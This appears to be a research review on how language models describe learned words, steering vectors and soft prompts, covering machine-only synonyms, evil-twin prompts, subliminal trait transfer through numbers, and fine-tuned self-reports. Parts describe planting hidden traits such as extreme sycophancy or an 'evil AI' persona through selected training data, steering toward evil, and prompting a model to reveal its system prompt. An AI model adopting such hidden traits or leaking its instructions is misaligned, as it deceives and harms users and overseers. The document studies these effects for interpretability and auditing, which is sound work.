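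Park and colleagues don't report any machine-only synonyms from Mistral, whose synonyms were mostly ordinary ones.

### What a machine-only synonym has to do

A machine-only synonym has to cause the behaviour, people have to find it unrelated to that behaviour, and it has to work better than an ordinary word in the same sentence. The preprint has good evidence that *lack* shortens answers, but little evidence on the other two points.

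The preprint contains no ratings from people. The only evidence that people find *lack* unrelated to brevity is that it surprised the researchers, who were hoping for *short* or *concise*. But people might not recognise *lack* as a synonym and still guess its effect. To test this, people who had never heard of the experiment could read "Give me a lack answer" and choose whether the reply would be long, short, flattering or wrong. If most chose "short", people too would understand *lack* as a request for brevity, though an odd one.

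The preprint also has no baseline of random words. This matters because the sentence "Give me a … answer" may itself make Gemma write less. None of the five synonyms for ~short means *short*, yet every one of them cut Gemma's usual 787 words substantially:

| Word in the request | Average length | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| identical | 381 words | 58% |
| precise | 451 words | 48% |
| exact | 537 words | 36% |
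| corresponding | 569 words | 31% |
| accurate | 597 words | 27% |

Asking Gemma for a "corresponding answer" removes over 200 words, though it's hard to say what that phrase would mean for a question about brain cells. *Accurate* is the initial word of ~short, so its 27 percent is the effect the request had before any training. Even *detailed* didn't make answers longer than usual. The preprint gives its average as 733 words in one place and 773 in another, both below the default of 778. Gemma may simply give shorter answers when asked for "an answer" of any kind. *Record* is evidence against a uniform effect, because it barely changed the number of sentences. Nobody has published the length of Gemma's answers to a plain "Give me an answer".

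A proper baseline would be easy to collect by putting each of 200 random common words into the request for the same 100 questions. The sample should include plenty of nouns, because *lack* is a noun. Generating the 20,000 answers would be a small job for a model that runs on a laptop. If 30 of the 200 words brought the average below 15.8 sentences, *lack* would be unremarkable. The researchers also picked *lack* from a list of ten, and the preprint gives no scores for the other nine, so the fair comparison is between the best of Gemma's ten words and the best of ten random ones.

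Hewitt and colleagues kept the claim about machine-only synonyms in the abstract of the version they published in 2026.

### Why *lack* might shorten an answer

The simplest explanation is that *lack* has its usual meaning. A "lack answer" sounds like an answer that lacks something, and a reader trying to make sense of the phrase might well reply with the bare minimum. The scores for *unparalleled* and *nonfunctional* suggest that Gemma often reads these odd requests as ordinary English. If it does so here, *bare*, *scant* and *missing* should also shorten answers in most capable models, and people should be able to guess the effect.

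Another possibility is that models learned an association from their training text that people have only weakly or not at all. For example, *lack* often begins clipped phrases in checklists and reports, such as "lack of funds" or "lack of evidence", so it might make a model more likely to write in that style. Models trained on similar text would then respond to *lack* in similar ways, even if people couldn't guess how.

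The effect could also be an accident of the numbers inside Gemma, where the row for *lack* might happen to resemble a vector that produces short answers, for reasons unrelated to how anyone uses the word. In that case, *lack* shouldn't work on a model with different numbers, but it also worked on Gemini. This evidence is weakened by the fact that both models come from Google, which describes Gemma as based on Gemini research and technology. An effect on OpenAI's GPT-5, which the published version also tests, would be strong evidence against an accident in Google's models. It wouldn't help choose between the other two explanations, since both predict it.

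Tokens can be parts of words, so a strange word can work simply because it shares a token with a sensible one. Hewitt and colleagues rule out this explanation for *lack*, which shares no tokens with any synonym for brevity they could think of, such as *laconic*.

### Gibberish that works on many models

Shared pieces do seem to explain an earlier case. In 2022 researchers found that the image generator DALL-E 2 drew birds when given the phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais". Raphaël Millière pointed out that the phrase resembles *Apodidae* and *Ploceidae*, the Latin names of two bird families. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) mentions this case and shows that many ordinary prompts have unreadable equivalents.

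They started with a normal prompt, such as "Describe the star formation process", and had Vicuna, an open chatbot, write 100 responses to it. They then searched for a different string of tokens that made those same responses as probable as possible. The search changes one token at a time. At each step, a calculation suggests which replacements are likely to help, the program tries a sample of them, and it keeps the best. The distance between the original prompt and its "evil twin" is the average, over responses *d* to the original, of

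log p(*d* | original) − log p(*d* | twin)

A distance of zero would mean that the two prompts produce identical distributions of responses. For the prompt about stars, the search found a string at a distance of 4.4 that includes "bundcules" and "cation of stars efect". GPT-4, after reading the 100 responses, guessed that the prompt was "What leads to the creation of new stars?" This is a good paraphrase in sensible English, but its distance was 16.3, so by this measure the gibberish is much closer to the original.

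The twins also worked on models that weren't used in the search. GPT-4 judged how well each model's responses to 100 twins answered the original prompts. It gave the top rating to 75 of Gemini Pro's responses, 62 of its own and 36 of Claude 3 Haiku's. Vicuna itself got 71 top ratings. Strange text that works on one model often works on another, even one from a different company, so it would not be surprising if *lack* did too.

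But the twins keep some recognizable words from the originals. The one about stars contains *stars*, and the twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" contains *aerate soil*. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, measured how much these words contribute. They searched for garbled versions of short passages that two models could translate back into the originals, then asked five other models questions about the passages. As a baseline, they shuffled the words of each original and added stray exclamation marks.

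| Version of the passage | Correct answers about invented facts | Correct answers to simple maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled, with exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |

The garbled text did far better than the shuffled text, so the search found something that scrambled keywords alone don't provide. But the keywords mattered too, because the results were much worse when Duan and colleagues kept the original words out of the search. They also looked inside the models and found that words from the original passage had the most influence, and that the models partly put them back in order. So these strings are mostly noisy copies of readable sentences. *Lack* is different because it is a single ordinary English word, with no hidden copy of *short* around it.

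One of their findings may still apply to *lack*. As a model read the question that followed a garbled passage, especially the words related to the passage, its internal representation of the passage moved closer to that of the original. Context helps a model interpret unclear text. In "Give me a lack answer", the rest of the sentence shows Gemma that *lack* describes some quality of an answer, and brevity is one of the few qualities that fit.

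It isn't clear how much of a garbled prompt people could learn to read. Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for unknown text and found that this usually disturbed the twins more than the original prompts, which suggests that even the parts that look like gibberish matter. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, tried up to 10,000 replacements for each token in a set of ten-token prompts and got a more reassuring result. They could shorten nearly three quarters of the prompts without changing the model's output. Of the remaining tokens, 76 percent had at least one substitute that left the output unchanged. Some were fillers that hundreds of unrelated tokens could replace, while others were keywords with few substitutes, often close in meaning, such as *Irish* for *Ireland*.

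The four researchers also marked the tokens they thought were important. These had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the others, so the researchers' judgements were fairly good. However, they made them after seeing what each prompt produced. Anyone who hears that *lack* shortens answers and then finds the reason obvious is also judging after the fact. A test of whether people understand *lack* therefore has to ask them to predict its effect before they know the result.

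### Numbers that make a model prefer owls

Research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, offers a better example of a word that only a machine could connect with its effect. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that when they told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. In *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025), Zur, Loftus and colleagues found that a prompt could have a similar effect without any training. When they told a Qwen model that it loved the number 23, the probability that it named *cat* as its favourite animal rose from 1 percent to 90 percent. When they used 087 instead, *owl* rose from 1 percent to become one of the five most likely answers.

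They attribute this to what they call token entanglement. A model has tens of thousands of tokens but represents its next choice with only a few thousand numbers, so the vectors it uses to score the tokens have to overlap. Anything that makes *owl* more probable may also make 087 slightly more probable, and vice versa. They found these entangled numbers by telling the model to love an animal and checking which number became most probable. The method worked for 12 of 18 animals.

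In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) tested 56 animals on a small Llama model. At least one number raised the animal's probability for 52 of them (93 percent) when measured by a ratio, but for only 41 (73 percent) under a corrected measure. In a smaller comparison, the effect appeared for 18 of 20 animals in the version trained to follow instructions, but for only 1 of 20 in the version without that training. The two versions have nearly identical output vectors, so overlap between those vectors can't fully explain the effect.

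Their experiment has the same weakness as the one with *lack*. They compared the best number for each animal with an empty prompt, so some of the increase may come from the words "you love" and some from picking the best of many numbers. They suggest a neutral sentence, such as "the number is 23", as a control, but haven't run it.

In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) tested the explanation more directly, with 18 animals and 1,110 numbers. If overlap drives the effect, numbers whose output vectors are more similar to an animal's should raise that animal's probability more. The average correlation was positive but weak, at 0.19 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.11 in a 70-billion-parameter one, so similarity accounts for at most a few percent of the variation. Two Qwen models, which split numbers into separate digits, showed no positive correlation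 once Velmurugan compared only numbers of the same length.

Token entanglement may not be needed for subliminal learning either. According to *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, presented at ICLR in 2026, the trait passes through a small set of tokens where models with different biases would have chosen different tokens. That result is about training, so it does not explain the effect of telling a model to love 23.

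Entanglement would not explain *lack* very well even if the theory were better supported, because it links one token to another, while *lack* changes the length and style of a whole answer. Entanglement could still be involved if *lack* raised the probability of the full stop, or of the token that ends a reply. Anyone with a copy of Gemma could check this by comparing those probabilities under *lack*, *record* and a few dozen random nouns.

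## Describing a concept that nobody has labelled

Each of the seven main words began as an English instruction, so anyone who doubts Gemma's description of ~flattery can check it against the instruction. Asking a model would be far more useful for a pattern with no instruction behind it, such as one a model picked up from its data without anybody noticing. It may also work less well there. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* leaves open whether models are worse at describing concepts that aren't closely tied to particular words.

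When a concept has no label, a description of it is hard to check, so most experiments use a concept that a program can measure, or hide a label that the researchers know.

### A word with a measurement but no name

In the work of Hewitt and colleagues, the concept closest to one that nobody has labelled is ~likely. An answer counts as ~likely if Gemini gives it a probability per byte at least about 3 percent higher than that of a reference answer to the same question. Measuring probability per byte keeps short answers from having an automatic advantage.

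People can understand this definition but can't easily apply it. Few could read two tiramisu recipes and say which one Gemini would be more likely to write.

The researchers trained ~likely together with two other words, one for short answers and one, ~numerical, for answers with more numbers. They checked each training answer against all three definitions, so the training requests included combinations such as "Give me a ~numerical, ~likely answer." ~likely was hard to learn. In a trial run, its loss fell less than a tenth as far as the loss for easier words, so they gave examples that met only the ~likely definition ten times the usual weight.

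Gemma's answers met the definition 67 percent of the time when the prompt asked for a ~likely answer, and 28 percent when it gave five examples instead of the learned word.

Neither the preprint nor the abstract of the version published at ICLR mentions a description of ~likely, though. The published scores suggest what a description might leave out.

| Learned words in the request | Answers that are short | Answers that are likely |
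|---|---|---|
| ~short | 74% | 72% |
| ~likely | 63% | 67% |
| ~numerical | 5% | 10% |
| ~numerical and ~likely | 4% | 24% |

Asking for a ~short answer produced likely answers slightly more often than asking for a ~likely one. This version of ~short may partly mean "likely", since many of the training answers were both short and likely. But few-shot prompting, which uses no learned word, shows the same pattern. Five examples of short answers produced likely answers 52 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as five examples of likely answers did.

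If Gemma described ~likely as "brief", the description might do about as well as the word in a plug-in evaluation, but it would still be incomplete. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the model does more than shorten its answers, because it rarely shortens them when it is also asked for numbers. Even then, ~likely raises the share of likely answers from 10 to 24 percent, and nobody has a word for whatever produces that increase.

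The same combination would make a good test. One could ask Gemma what ~likely means, put its description next to ~numerical in a request, and count the likely answers. If the description covers only brevity, it should either add very little or make the answers short, which ~likely doesn't do here.

### An evil vector that comes out as dread

Sometimes researchers have a label, but it may be wrong. This can easily happen with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations (the numbers it computes between layers) to push its behaviour towards some trait. Researchers usually base a vector's name on the prompts they used to build it, but the vector can contain more than its name suggests.

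A 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used learned words to check three such names. The experimenters made the "evil" vector using a method from Anthropic. They had the model answer the same questions in an evil way and in a normal way, averaged its activations over each set of answers, and subtracted the normal average from the evil one. When they steered the model with this vector, a judge rated its answers 92.89 out of 100 for evil, so the name seemed right.

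They then trained two kinds of learned word, one on answers the model had written when prompted to be evil and the other on answers it had written while the vector was steering it. When asked about the words, the model described the first kind as something evil, but it mostly described the second as existential dread, with a masochistic streak and only a hint of evil.

The wording of the questions can't easily explain this difference, because it was the same for both words. Something in the steered answers must have led to the talk of dread.

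To find out whether the vector itself contained dread, the experimenters measured how far different texts point along it. They ran each text through the unmodified model and averaged the activations into a single vector *h*. The projection of the text on the steering vector *v* is then

*h* · *v* / |*v*|

and a larger value means a closer match. They prompted the model for text that was "dreadful but not evil". Asked how to become powerful, for example, the model replied that power is a grim mirage in an uncaring cosmos. These gloomy texts matched the vector about as well as the steered ones did, but the judge gave them only 18.71 for evil.

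A text can therefore match the "evil" vector closely while containing very little evil. The experimenters also tried the reverse, using a detailed prompt to produce text that was evil but not dreadful, and that text matched the vector slightly less well. They treat this as mild evidence that "dread" is the better name.

The description isn't a complete name either. Answers written with the steered-data word scored 80.21 for evil, so someone who had read only the description would expect bleak answers and get many harmful ones. The experimenters think the model's version of dread leads to evil unless the prompt forbids it. Prompting for dread without mentioning evil would test this. An evil score near 80 would support their explanation, while a score near 19 would mean the description had left out the most important thing about the word.

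The results for the other two vectors were less dramatic:

- *Sycophancy.* The model described the steered-data word mainly as warmth. Its synonyms, which included "smitten" and "head-over-heels", sound more like infatuation. Text that was "warm but not sycophantic" matched the vector well and scored 55.37 for sycophancy, compared with 89.13 for steered text. That is a much smaller drop than for evil, so warmth and sycophancy may be hard to separate, at least for this judge.
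- *Hallucination.* The model described the word as mysticism, and mystical text matched the vector. Its hallucination score didn't fall much, though, possibly because of how the judge counted. Mystical answers tended to correct a false premise and then play along with it, for instance by saying that Kennedy never met any aliens and then imagining that he did. The judge counted such answers as hallucinations.

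The learned words also matched the vectors surprisingly well. Answers written with the steered-data word for evil were closer to the evil vector than the steered answers the word was trained on, by more than two standard deviations. This wasn't just an effect of training on steered answers, because a new steering vector made from the same answers didn't show it. The pattern held across several training runs, traits and steering strengths, but only on one model. Because the finding is about scores, it doesn't establish that every retrained word for evil would again come out as dread.

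People who discussed the experiment online raised several objections, one being that the supposedly evil answers were never very evil. Most people would find them melodramatic, since cruel people generally sound ordinary, and the model may have been imitating an actor playing a villain. In that case, the talk of dread would accurately describe a badly chosen set of examples, as would a description of the invented word ~careful that mentioned its two-sentence answers. But the word trained on the prompted answers came out as plainly evil, so melodrama in those answers can't be the whole explanation.

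A similar objection came up about sycophancy. The most sycophantic chatbots have tended to address users rather like new lovers, so "smitten" may describe the trait well in a chatbot, even though a flatterer in an office behaves differently.

The objection that most weakens the evidence is that the projection reduces thousands of numbers to one, so two texts can match the vector equally well and differ in every other respect. The gloomy texts show that dread is one way to score highly on this measure, but not that dread is what the learned word means to the model. The person who raised this objection thought the results were more informative about how much unintended meaning steering vectors carry, and about how hard it is to train a word that a model will describe faithfully.

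### Recovering an instruction from numbers

Hu and colleagues can check their descriptions more strictly, because they know the instruction used to generate their number lists, which was to love an animal. Their method, SALVE, has to recover that instruction in readable English from the numbers alone.

In theory the numbers contain enough information. Let L(*s*) be the average loss on the number lists with a prompt *s* in place, and let *s*\* be the hidden instruction. Then

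L(*s*) = L(*s*\*) + average of [log p(*y* | *x*, *s*\*) − log p(*y* | *x*, *s*)]

where *x* is the request to continue a list and *y* is the continuation. The average on the right is the same distance that researchers used to compare ordinary prompts with their unreadable "evil twins", and with unlimited data it can't be negative. So no other prompt can fit the numbers better than the instruction that produced them. Hu and colleagues also show that, under mild conditions, no other prompt can fit them equally well. Their real data don't quite meet the assumptions, since there are only 10,000 lists, some sampling settings rule out improbable tokens, and a filter removes badly formatted lists.

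The practical difficulty is that there are far too many possible prompts to try. SALVE narrows the search in three steps.

1. *Train a soft prompt.* With the model frozen, the researchers train the soft prompt on the number lists, in the place where a chatbot's system prompt would go. (A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation.)
2. *Ask the model to repeat it.* With the vectors still in place, a user message asks the model to reply with its system prompt and nothing else. In one version the prefill is just an opening quotation mark. The researchers alternate between four wordings of the request.
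3. *Build up the text one sentence at a time.* The model proposes 16 possible next sentences for each of the four best texts so far. The program puts each of the 64 resulting texts in the system prompt, without the trained vectors, and measures the loss on 256 number lists. It keeps the four texts with the lowest loss and repeats this for up to 12 rounds. The final answer is the text with the lowest loss at any stage.

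The third step is there because a single reply is unreliable. The model often describes its system prompt as something generic about being a helpful assistant, or repeats the user's request. Searching sentence by sentence is possible because the loss on the beginning of a text usually predicts the loss on the whole text well.

Here, training loss replaces the ratings and word counts used in plug-in evaluation, so nobody has to decide in advance which trait to measure, and no judge is involved. This suits a concept without a label. For example, the program can rank a text about cats above a text about dogs even if nobody thought to measure anything about animals.

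For one set of cat data, SALVE's text described an enthusiastic assistant with a profound love for cats. SALVE named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, while LARGO, a precursor from research on attacking chatbots, named it in 7. The sentence-level search wasn't essential for this task, because a simpler version that collected complete replies and kept the best one also named the animal in 18 runs.

Another comparison by Hu and colleagues bears on whether asking the model adds anything. They gave a different model, GPT-5.4-mini, samples of the number lists and had it propose prompts over 50 rounds, with the loss of its earlier proposals as feedback. It never named the animal in 20 runs. Its proposals included acting as a strict solver of number puzzles, a sensible guess from the numbers alone. When the hidden instruction was to use only the digits 6 and 7, a pattern anyone can notice, the same procedure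 recovered it in all five runs.

For a word like ~like, a summariser could have noticed the habit by reading Gemma's answers. Nobody can do that with the animal data, so the animal result is better evidence that questioning a model can reveal information that reading the examples can't. The model could still be displaying the trait rather than describing it, but this matters less when the program then tests each text with the soft prompt removed.

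The recovered text describes the data, and a model trained on that data may not behave as the text suggests. On two Llama 3 models, ordinary fine-tuning on the numbers hardly changed which animal the model preferred, yet SALVE could still recover the animal's name. The researchers suspected that this kind of fine-tuning is a poor way to make a model absorb an instruction. The preference did appear when they trained only the model's embedding table and, in a separate test, when they added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt. So a warning based on SALVE's text might come true under one training method but not under another.

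The match was closer in another experiment, where the researchers diluted Qwen's animal data with unrelated numbers. SALVE started naming the animal at about the dilution where fine-tuned models started to prefer it.

### When no sentence fits exactly

The animal data are a favourable case, because a short English text is known to fit them perfectly. A concept that nobody has labelled may have no such text. Hu and colleagues tested a case closer to this, and SALVE did much worse. They used a steering vector, with no instruction, to make the model love an animal. They fitted the vector to 50 example answers that named the animal, then made it as strong as they could without spoiling the format of the number lists.

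| How the model came to love the animal | Model | Runs in which the text names it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | 18 of 20 |
| Steering vector | Qwen2.5-7B | 14 of 36 |
| Steering vector | Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 36 |
| Steering vector | OLMo-3-7B | 3 of 36 |

Even the total of 22 out of 108 for steered models is generous, because a text counts as a success if it contains the animal's name anywhere. One successful text for "eagle" is a long, repetitive list of eagles, falcons, hawks and owls. One for "dog" is a question about whether owners should have all dogs neutered. Another is an instruction to write a sentence using the words *dog*, *cat*, *owner*, *park* and *play*, which gives a reader no reason to guess that the hidden preference is for dogs rather than cats.

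In another 36 runs, the search evaluated a text that named the animal but selected another with a lower loss. Hu and colleagues think a more generic prompt sometimes fits the numbers better. This is a weakness of scoring by training loss. If no text fits exactly, the text with the lowest loss is the one that explains the most about the numbers overall, and the hidden trait may have only a small influence on them. Anyone using SALVE to look for an unknown trait should therefore read the rejected texts as well as the selected one. The researchers suggest recovering several prompts for each dataset, or dividing the data into parts and finding a prompt for each.

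The search by sentences did help here, since keeping the best complete reply named the animal in only 9 of the 108 runs.

The same problem would arise with the "evil" vector. If it is a mixture of dread and evil for which English has no exact word, SALVE would return the nearest text it could find, and a low loss relative to other texts wouldn't show how close that text was. Reporting the soft prompt's own loss next to the text's loss would help. A large gap between them would mean that the soft prompt contained something useful that the text didn't express.

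The researchers also tried SALVE on more ordinary data, a public collection of paired responses with one marked as better. They scored each pair by how much a hidden prompt would increase a model's preference for the response marked as better, then kept the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs out of 740,000. One hidden prompt called for extreme sycophancy and another for an evil AI. The selected pairs look unrelated to these prompts, but training on them makes various models more sycophantic or more harmful.

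An auditor model made five guesses from each of SALVE's texts for these data. At least one guess was right 65 percent of the time for sycophancy and 75 percent for the evil AI. For randomly selected pairs, the success rate was nearly always zero. The exception was a run that produced an empty text, where the guesses still included sycophancy in four out of ten attempts. This is only one text, but it suggests that sycophancy is a natural guess for anyone asked what might be wrong with a chatbot, and that a 40 percent success rate for that trait may mean very little.

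Some of the texts contain details with no apparent basis in the data. One for the sycophancy data gives precise percentages for how often the model should include pictures of cats, and none of the guesses based on it were right. For randomly selected pairs, OLMo 3 twice wrote that it was DeepSeek R1, a model from another company. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the texts can contain invented content and reflect the biases of the model that writes them. They add that nobody understands well why models can put soft prompts into words. They mention that this ability may resemble the way fine-tuned models can sometimes describe their trained behaviour.

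To look for invented details, one could delete each sentence from a recovered text in turn and measure the loss again on lists or pairs that the search never used. This test is simple, but the researchers don't report using it. If removing the remark about cat pictures doesn't change the loss, the data give no reason to believe the remark. If the loss rises, the sentence was helping to lower it, though the reason may have little to do with the sentence's meaning in English.

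### Training a model to translate

A model can also learn to describe trained vectors by training on examples of good descriptions. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained soft prompts of 20 vectors for many tasks and paired each soft prompt with an English description of its task. They then fine-tuned a copy of the same Llama model to generate the description from the vectors.

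They made two of these translators. The one for sorting tasks learned to list a dataset's labels, using 5,500 small datasets that each had five related labels, such as *music*, *films*, *books*, *art* and *software*. The general one learned to write instructions, using 539 varied language tasks and ten paraphrases of each instruction.

They compared the translators with InSPEcT, a method from 2024 that needs no training. InSPEcT takes the activations that a soft prompt produces at one layer and inserts them at another layer while the model reads a request for a description. Most pairs of layers produce nonsense. The Llama model has 1,024 possible pairs, and trying them all took about 25 minutes per task, or about nine days for the general collection. Building a translator took about three days in total.

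| Actual task | Translator's text | InSPEcT's text |
|---|---|---|
| Sort sentences by instrument: drum, piano, violin, flute, guitar | A list of all five, plus harp, cello and banjo | Say whether Shakespeare or Marlowe wrote a text |
| Say whether one sentence could plausibly be the result of another | Say whether an explanation of a plot hole is plausible | Make a noun from the first letter of the input |
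| Rate the sentiment of a text from terrible to great | Sort texts into invitations, calls to retweet and information | Identify whether the sentiment is positive, negative or neutral |

The first of the translators' texts comes from the sorting translator, and the other two come from the general one. On sentiment, InSPEcT was much closer to the truth than the general translator, although the sorting translator found all five labels. The general translator's mistake is also harder to spot, because it reads like a good instruction. A model trained only to write task instructions will produce one even when it has extracted no information from the vectors, so fluency is even weaker evidence of accuracy here than it is for Gemma's descriptions.

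Kongsomjit and colleagues therefore used the texts as prompts on 96 tasks that the general translator had not seen. For each task, they generated ten texts, kept the one that did best on the training examples, and tested it on new examples. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. The soft prompts averaged about 0.7 and the translator's texts averaged 0.22, roughly 32 percent of the soft prompts' performance. InSPEcT's texts reached 13 percent.

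The figure of 32 percent reflects how much a short instruction leaves out more than how often the translator is wrong. The human-written instructions did only slightly better than the translator's texts, and a quarter of the translator's texts did at least as well as the human ones. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from things that no instruction mentioned. A soft prompt learns from 450 examples and can pick up the exact format and wording of the expected answers, while someone reading the instruction has to guess them.

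About 84 percent of the translator's texts matched or beat a generic request to predict the output, but that request is easy to beat because it gives no information about the task. The researchers read the texts and judged that most were partly related to the task, some were essentially right, and others were far off.

The translator's texts also worked on GPT-4o mini, which had no part in the training. If they had worked only because of quirks of Llama, as some machine-only synonyms might, they would probably have failed on another company's model. InSPEcT's texts did worse on GPT-4o mini than the generic request.

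The main problem with describing unlabelled concepts is that all the training descriptions were written for tasks that people had already defined. The translator learns to describe the task but not how the soft prompt solves it, because none of its training texts contained that information. Kongsomjit and colleagues give the example of sentiment, which a soft prompt might judge partly by counting negative words. Their translator could identify the task as sentiment, but it would not have learned to mention the counting, which is the part a researcher wouldn't already know.

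One suggestion is to build new tasks by combining simpler ones that the translator can already recognise, and to train it to list the parts. This might work for a concept that is an unusual combination of familiar ones, such as a mix of dread and evil. It is less likely to work for a concept whose parts have no names either.

Leaving a whole subject out of a translator's training would give some idea of the limits. If a translator had never seen a description of any task involving emotion, its description of a soft prompt for sentiment would show whether it can describe something new or only choose the closest description it has learned. The experiments so far partly test this. On seven outside datasets, the general translator named at least some of the right labels for six, including *truthful* and *deceptive* for a set of fake reviews. But its training tasks were so varied that some of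 them may well have resembled these.

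## How fine-tuned models report their own trained behaviour

Fine-tuning adds no new word to ask about, so researchers ask a fine-tuned model about itself to find out what it has learned. The model sometimes describes its new behaviour correctly, even though no training example described it. Such reports came before the experiments with ~wrong, and Hewitt and colleagues present their method as extending the idea.

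### Risky choices, insecure code and a secret word

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me about yourself*, fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour and then asked about it, with no examples in the prompt. They used three settings:

- *Risky choices.* The model chose between two options, such as a small certain reward and a 50 percent chance of a large one. Its training answers always took the risky option, but nothing labelled that option as risky.
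- *Insecure code.* The model wrote software with security flaws.
- *A secret word.* The model played Make Me Say, a game in which it tries to get another person to say a target word, such as *ring*. It fails if it says the word itself or if the other person works out what the word is.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes an exchange in which a model trained on risky choices was asked how it would describe its predisposition when choosing between two lotteries. The model answered "Risk-seeking".

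*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the three settings on open Gemma and Qwen models. After fine-tuning across all layers, the models described their behaviour correctly in 100 percent of answers about risk and 82 percent of answers about code. Answers about the secret word were correct 72 percent of the time when the word was *ring* and 68 percent when it was *spring*.

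These percentages need a baseline, because a model might call itself a risk-taker after any training about lotteries. Betley and colleagues also trained models on the safe options, and those models reported a preference for safety. Bozoukov and colleagues give no score for their original models, but another of their experiments gives a rough substitute. When they pushed a model towards insecure code and asked about risk, it gave the risk-taker's answer only about 10 percent of the time, compared with around 20 percent in the opposite direction.

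Most of the questions about risk and code allow only a word or a number as an answer, for example "Do you write secure or insecure code?" A model can get this right with only a slight preference for one of two words. The questions about the secret word are more open, asking for a dictionary definition of the word, a situation in which it would come up, or the title of a film that contains it. (The game had trained the model to avoid saying the word, and a definition lets it reveal the word without doing so.) Fine-tuned models have therefore passed more than multiple-choice tests. But even the open questions have a short correct answer, whereas Gemma had to describe ~wrong responses without knowing what kind of description anyone wanted.

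### Learning what no example states

Researchers call the wider ability out-of-context reasoning. The model uses information from its training that is absent from the prompt, without having been trained to use it that way. *Taken out of context* (2023) introduced the term with an experiment that tested whether a model would act on descriptions it had been trained on. The researchers fine-tuned the model on statements about fictional chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that speaks German. When they later prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the prompt didn't mention the language.

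*Connecting the Dots* (2024) trains models on examples and tests whether they can describe what they learned, as Betley and colleagues do. In the general setup, every training document depends on a hidden fact *z*, but none states it, and most don't contain enough information to work it out. The test questions also depend on *z* but look nothing like the training documents.

In one task, the model had to infer the identity of "City 50337". The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of the distance or direction between this city and known ones, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model learned to predict such distances with an average error of 283 kilometres. When asked, it could often identify the city as Paris and name a common food there. Other models learned the bias of a coin from single flips, or wrote out a function after seeing only its inputs and outputs.

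Each model learned five unknown cities at once, which gave the researchers a good baseline. They could check how often it said "Paris" when asked about the four that weren't Paris. The models said "Paris" more often than this when asked about the right city, which means they had attached Paris to the right name and hadn't merely become more likely to say "Paris" in general.

The models also seem to have made these inferences during training. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the same documents in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities or the coins. Fine-tuning was unreliable too, and the model never learned some of the functions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups these results with those of Betley and colleagues as cases where a model infers a common pattern from many observations.

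"City 50337" is much like a learned word, since the model knows it only from how it is used. The main difference is that fine-tuning could change weights anywhere in the model. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) removed most of that difference by freezing a larger Gemma model and training a single vector, which they added at one layer and only at the codename's tokens. The model could then identify a function such as 3*x* + 2 from a meaningless six-letter name. The best layer for that function was near the start of the model, so the vector worked almost like a new row in the embedding table. This is probably the closest independent evidence that a frozen model can say what one trained vector stands for, although the model was scored on producing a single correct token, not a written description.

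When they repeated the training for the same function, the vectors pointed in quite different directions but worked equally well as names for it. Two copies of ~flattery could therefore mean the same thing even if their rows were far apart. They also found that when they fine-tuned all layers, the model almost completely failed at the codename tasks, probably because it overfitted. Training only one vector may make a good description more likely.

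### The two kinds of experiment side by side

| | Learned word | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| What training changes | One row of the embedding table | Weights in one or more layers, or a small adapter added to them |
| When the change has an effect | When the word is in the prompt | In every conversation, unless the behaviour has a trigger |
| What the question is about | The word, or how the model will respond to it | The model's own habits |
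| Usual form of the answer | Synonyms, a description or an instruction | A word, a number or a choice, and sometimes a definition or free description |
| How to get the original model back | Leave the word out | Keep a copy, or remove the adapter |

Describing itself is in one respect harder for a fine-tuned model than explaining ~wrong is for Gemma. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* points out that companies train chatbots extensively to describe themselves as helpful and harmless, and that a fine-tuned model tends to fall back on this description. Gemma has no stock answer about ~wrong, but it may mistake the word for a typing error, whereas any chatbot understands "you" in a question about itself.

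The difference in the last row of the table affects the model as well as the researcher. Gemma can still produce both ~wrong and ordinary answers, so a researcher can ask it to contrast them in one prompt. A fine-tuned model can't run its former self, so if a researcher asks "How did your behaviour change?", it can no longer observe the old behaviour to make the comparison.

### How little training a report needs

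Most of these experiments fine-tune with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*, the simplest kind, a rank-1 adapter, changes the output to

*Wx* + α(*a* · *x*)*b*

Training sets the two vectors *a* and *b*, and α is a fixed constant. The adapter always pushes the output along *b*, by an amount that depends on the input. Bozoukov and colleagues tried both this adapter and a steering vector, which is simpler because it adds the same *v* every time, giving *Wx* + *v*.

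| Added to the model | Risk | Code | *ring* | *spring* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter on every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Steering vector extracted from an adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Steering vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The figures for the rank-1 adapter are slightly inflated because they come from the best-performing layer. Still, a single vector recovers nearly everything, with a modest loss on the secret words.

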